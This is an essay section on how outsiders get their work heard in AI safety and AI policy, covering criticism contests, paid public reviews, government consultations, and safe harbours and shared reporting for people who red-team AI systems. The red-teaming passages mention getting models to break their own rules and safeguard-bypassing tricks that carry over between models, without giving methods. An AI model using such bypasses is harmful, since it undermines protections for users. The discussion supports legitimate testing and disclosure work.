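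These arguments apply best to a small group that the rest of the world ignores. Such a group is accountable to nobody, and its mistakes do little harm. By 2026, members of this community were advising governments, and one of its funders expected to give away over $1 billion in a year. The original reason for building separate institutions has weakened as universities have become interested, while mistakes have become more harmful. Shared vocabulary and trust are still useful for running experiments, but they are a weaker justification for choosing a country's priorities in private.

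The community's own priorities have moved toward political work, which requires the cooperation of people who have never read the forums. In the February 2026 survey, advocacy and policy were among respondents' top answers for areas that most needed significantly more resources. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14.

### Critics have gates too

The people who study AI ethics, including bias, privacy and the effects of AI on workers, also mostly work with each other. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 (*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2025). They used keywords to sort authors into safety, ethics or a mixture. Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with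 other ethics researchers. Both figures would have been roughly a quarter if these authors had chosen partners at random.

Specialists in any two subjects would tend to cluster like this, so the figures do not prove hostility. The divide is also less complete than it looks, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers used keywords from both fields. The analysis leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety work appears, but it does not support the idea that AI safety is closed and its critics are open.

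Critics of the AI industry also choose whom to publish. The *First Monday* study appeared in a special issue whose contributors were critical of the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own journals. An editor collecting papers around that argument is unlikely to include a defence of Anthropic. This is normal for a special issue, but it made the study's authors less likely to encounter objections from the people they described.

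Some critics also want to replace one set of questions with another. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the unstated assumptions behind arguments that AI could destroy humanity. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI fits into society. Longino would want those assumptions checked, but someone who believes the worst outcome is likely would call the recommendation a way of shutting down discussion.

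Critics of the industry can share errors as well. Hao's claim about water in Chile was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and it stood for months in a widely read book before Masley checked it. Many of the book's readers presumably already disliked big technology companies and had little reason to doubt the claim.

Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between AI safety and AI ethics research. When they removed the 300 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.5%. A safety researcher's chance of hearing a serious objection from an ethics researcher may therefore depend on a few hundred people who work with both fields.

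## Which arrangements let outsiders in while keeping standards?

Outsiders who know nobody in the field need another way to get their work read and checked. Organisations have tried prizes for criticism, paid public reviews of finished papers, government consultations, and legal protection for people who test AI systems. Each offers one or two benefits of an affiliation, such as readers, money or access to a model, without giving anyone a job.

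### Prizes for criticism

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about AI. Entrants could discuss how likely AGI was by 2043, or how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The published rules excluded Open Philanthropy's staff, their immediate families, people under 18 and residents of some countries, but did not require credentials.

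The first round of judging was blind and removed only entries that weren't made in good faith. Staff then chose at least 24 finalists and six winners. Two thirds of the judgement depended on whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on whether it clarified the concepts. The judges stayed anonymous so that nobody could write for a particular person, but entrants knew that the judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from 5% to 50% for the chance of catastrophe.

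Schukraft (2023), who organised the contest, reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it attracted 135 entries. The winners received between $25,000 and $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, shared one of the two first prizes with two co-authors. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University who already wrote regularly on LessWrong, won the other. Neither worked at an AI policy institute, but both had research training. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a 2022 tournament that Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views.

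When a reader asked how much the contest had changed those views, Schukraft replied that the winning essays had not moved the judges "a ton". Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate, which was a hope stated in the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that nobody knew which of the winners' arguments the judges had accepted, so almost no one would know what to do with the essays. The announcement doesn't name any grant or estimate that changed.

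Readers also disputed the choice of winners. Halperin and his co-authors had argued that interest rates showed investors were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal but hadn't thought to enter it. Several readers found the rebuttal convincing, though one defended the original essay because investors lose money when they are wrong. Another reader regretted the lack of attention to Marius Hobbhahn's essay, which argued that a well-known forecast put AGI too far in the future. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so the judges may have passed over a more useful criticism than some they rewarded.

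Contests are also a poor source of income. The prizes averaged less than $1,700 per entry, and most entrants received nothing. If an essay took 100 hours, the average entrant earned about $17 an hour, so people with a salary or savings can more easily afford to enter.

The effective altruism contest of 2022 spread its money more widely, awarding $120,000 to 31 of its 341 submissions. The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme supplied the money. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad told potential entrants that they needed no connection with the movement and could stay anonymous. They promised that at least two judges would read every entry and that no judge could veto a winner. Most judges had ties to effective altruist organisations, although the panel also included an independent blogger.

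A judge who read 170 of the entries wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most people made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. Almost all the academic papers criticised a seriously outdated version of effective altruism. The judge's explanations included that the movement ignores its critics and that critics don't read what others have written. The judge also thought fundamental criticism takes about three years to change someone's mind, by which time the person has forgotten where the idea came from. If so, a survey of the judges a month after a contest will miss much of its effect.

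### What one organisation changed

The clearest evidence that criticism from this contest changed a decision comes from charity evaluation rather than AI. GiveWell recommends charities by estimating how much good each does per dollar. Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that it should treat the long-term benefits of deworming children as fading over time. Their critique won only a $1,000 prize, but GiveWell's *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest* says that it would probably reduce GiveWell's estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and that it would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. GiveWell gave the institute a further $20,000.

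If moving $2 million to other programmes did 20% more good, the gain would be worth $400,000, more than three times the contest's total prizes. But the institute's researchers evaluated charities for a living and might have published their critique without a contest.

Alex Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism, won the largest award, $25,000. He rebuilt GiveWell's model using methods from health economics and argued that GiveWell should calculate how uncertain its results were. GiveWell then held its own contest for criticism. It expected the entries to shift money between programmes but not to change which charities it recommended.

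GiveWell was slower to act on Bates's main recommendation. *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty* later examined three pages that GiveWell had cited as a start. Each page varied one assumption at a time, so none showed the combined uncertainty from all of them. Between January 2023 and June 2024, GiveWell granted $295 million to its top charities.

GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets, so a critic can change a particular number and calculate the effect. The AI 2027 forecasters had also published their model, and they paid their critics, as GiveWell did. Most opinions about AI policy do not rest on anything so easy to check, and a contest to critique them may produce good arguments that nobody acts on.

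Contests mainly reduce false rejections, because someone has to read every entry, and do less to prevent false acceptances. One reader of the 2023 results worried that people would trust the winning essays because Open Philanthropy had chosen them, even though its judges disagreed with some of the conclusions.

### Paid reviews in public

The Unjournal, a non-profit founded by the economist David Reinstein, pays specialists to review research that is already online. Its managers look for papers that could affect important decisions, and authors can suggest their own. They usually recruit two evaluators per paper and pay each a few hundred dollars. The evaluators write a report and score the paper from 0 to 100 against other serious research in the same area, with a range for each score to show how unsure they are. They can sign the report or stay anonymous, and the authors may reply. The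 Unjournal then publishes the reports, scores and any reply together.

No one accepts or rejects the paper, and its authors can still send it to a journal. A reader who sees a score of 60 with a range from 35 to 80 learns that the evaluator found the paper fairly good but was unsure, which the reader could not learn from a journal's acceptance. This mainly makes readers less likely to accept a bad paper, since anyone deciding whether to rely on it can read the criticism. It can also help an unknown author whose work gets a good report.

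The Unjournal focuses on economics and other quantitative social science, with AI policy a small part of its work. In early 2023 it published reviews of a paper that compared the value of spending on AI safety with that of spending on foods that could keep people alive after a global disaster. Bates was one of the three evaluators. His case shows how someone can become a reviewer by publishing good criticism, without first getting a job in the field.

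If two evaluations cost $800, the money Open Philanthropy offered in prizes would pay for about 280 pairs of evaluations, not counting the staff who arrange them. But The Unjournal, unlike an open contest, doesn't promise to evaluate every submission. Its managers might decline a policy graduate's forty-page paper on regulation because few people would act on it or because the argument isn't quantitative. No one appears to have measured whether its reviews have changed any decision about AI policy.

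### Asking the public

Governments often invite comments before they settle a policy, and an outsider can respond without an introduction. But an official may read a comment and change nothing. Showing that a comment had influence would require evidence that the policy would otherwise have been different.

In February 2025, the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. By the 15 March deadline, it had received more than 10,000 comments from AI companies, universities, advocacy groups and many individuals. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person about five months of full-time work. The plan came out on 23 July, just over four months after the deadline.

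Many artists and writers had asked the government to protect their copyright, but the plan did not address copyright. It did discourage states from regulating AI strictly, as some companies wanted. However, the administration had favoured light regulation before anyone commented, so the companies' comments may not be the reason. No published analysis appears to trace the plan's recommendations to particular comments.

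Research on other American rules suggests why individuals might have less influence than their numbers imply. *DOCKET* (2026) describes a theory that companies and law firms dominate consultations by writing in the technical and legal terms that agencies must address. In its data, 63% of industry comments focused on a single type of concern, while individuals, the most numerous group, spread theirs across all types. But nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical. The typical provision that attracted any comment had only two, so a well-informed outsider who picks a neglected clause may have little competition for officials' attention.

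Individuals may have little influence in other countries too. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines AI consultations in three countries, and its subtitle says that policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns. In Australia, 161 of the responses (over a third) came from individuals, 106 from firms and 66 from universities, think tanks and other research groups. These counts don't measure how much influence individuals had.

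A government can at least explain what it did with the comments it received, as California did. An expert group there published a draft report on AI policy in March 2025 and received over 60 responses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is the final version, and it summarises the criticism and describes how the group used it. Universities, businesses and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses. The summary doesn't identify who made which point, so readers can see that some comments had an effect but can't tell whether any of those came from outsiders.

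### Who shaped the European code?

The European Union gave participants a longer role when it drafted its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The code helps developers comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the process began in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia joined four working groups. They could comment on three drafts before the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

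The drafting of the EU's AI code of practice gave outsiders several chances to respond to actual wording. Some people praised it as inclusive, but Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports complaints that the drafting moved too fast and required too much technical knowledge. Both problems are worse for people who have to fit the work around another job.

Developers also had extra opportunities to comment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists separate workshops for them among its sources of feedback. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies used such access to weaken the code. It quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its conclusion is not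 neutral. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Observatory and another campaign group complained to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025 about conflicts of interest in the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati also say that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

The Commission had a practical reason to consult these companies more closely. They know which requirements are technically feasible, and a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. But this means each company can threaten to stay out, a power no other participant has. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent".

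The companies did not get everything they wanted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the final code, but Meta refused. The available evidence of unequal access is much stronger than the evidence of who was responsible for particular sentences. To measure influence properly, researchers would have to compare the submissions with the changes between drafts and check whether several groups had asked for the same change.

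Consultations can reduce the number of good ideas that are wrongly rejected, because they put unknown authors' work in front of officials. They do little to keep bad ideas from being accepted unless officials also check the claims, and nobody appears to have tested how well officials did this in either the American or the European process.

### Protecting people who test AI

Some outsiders have evidence a company would prefer not to publish. Reid Southen, an artist, found that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of existing films and characters. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-wrote, explains that most companies' terms of service forbid people to make an AI system break its own rules. The terms are meant to stop criminals, but they also cover researchers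 testing whether the safeguards work.

The paper proposes that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone for honest research that followed agreed rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to try not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and to offer a fair appeal if they do. Researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid damaging systems and report problems promptly. They would usually keep the details of those problems secret for an agreed period, often 90 days. The promises could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

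The legal safe harbour would protect only researchers who followed its rules, regardless of their affiliation, so nobody would need to judge strangers in advance. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers for access to accounts. That would limit companies' ability to favour their friends, but outsiders would still need an institution to vouch for them. The paper's other suggestion, an independent appeal after a suspension, suits outsiders better.

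OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though exactly what this covered remained unclear. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued for a safe harbour to American policymakers. The Department of Justice had said in 2022 that it would not prosecute honest security research, but this policy may not cover all AI research.

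HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researchers if others do. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects applicants for its testing network and decides which members to hire for each project. Anthropic says it supports publication but asks researchers to coordinate the timing.

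*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European code, goes further than these voluntary programmes by requiring companies that sign to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. A model is exempt if it is similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and must not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days.

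This closely resembles what Longpre and colleagues had proposed, though their paper may not have caused it. It applies only to the most advanced models of companies that signed. Those companies choose the evaluators, so the policy graduate might never get access. Someone testing a chatbot through an ordinary account may not be covered.

### Getting a report to the right company

Researchers who are free to test a model still have to report the faults they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports, broader safe harbours and a shared system for sending each report to every company affected. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and companies rarely pass such reports to competitors.

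In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind. They first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. They then consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including AI companies, security agencies and universities. People who submit reports wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted detail.

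The resulting form has six compulsory fields, and later questions depend on earlier answers. Users can download the finished report or send it to several companies, databases and security agencies at once. Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a separate route, because even possessing evidence of it may be illegal. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports through the system, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster.

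A report about a flaw is often easier to check than a policy essay. Suppose the policy graduate finds that a chatbot regularly tells people they cannot appeal a disability benefits decision when they can. The developer can repeat the questions and look up the law without knowing who sent the report. Making flaws easy to report therefore reduces false rejections, and the developer's checks limit false acceptances. But the developer might ignore the report, so outsiders also need the freedom to publish.

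The table compares the four arrangements.

| | Cost | Openness | Checking | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism contests | $225,000 for six prizes in 2023 and $120,000 for 31 in 2022, plus losing entrants' unpaid time | Almost anyone could enter | Judges read the entries but did not fully verify them | Little movement in judges' views on AI; GiveWell revised some charity estimates |
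| The Unjournal | A few hundred dollars per evaluator, plus staff time | Managers choose the papers, mostly in quantitative social science | Usually two specialists, whose reports are public | Effect on AI policy not measured |
| Government consultations | Officials' and commenters' time; totals not published | Anyone could comment in the US; nearly 1,000 people took part in the EU | No measured standard of accuracy | Outsiders' influence not measured; developers had extra access in the EU |
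| Safe harbours and shared flaw reports | Testers' time, and companies' spending on access and handling reports; totals not published | Varies by company; EU signatories choose their evaluators | Rules of conduct, and companies can try to reproduce a flaw | Partial adoption; effect on flaws found or fixed not measured |
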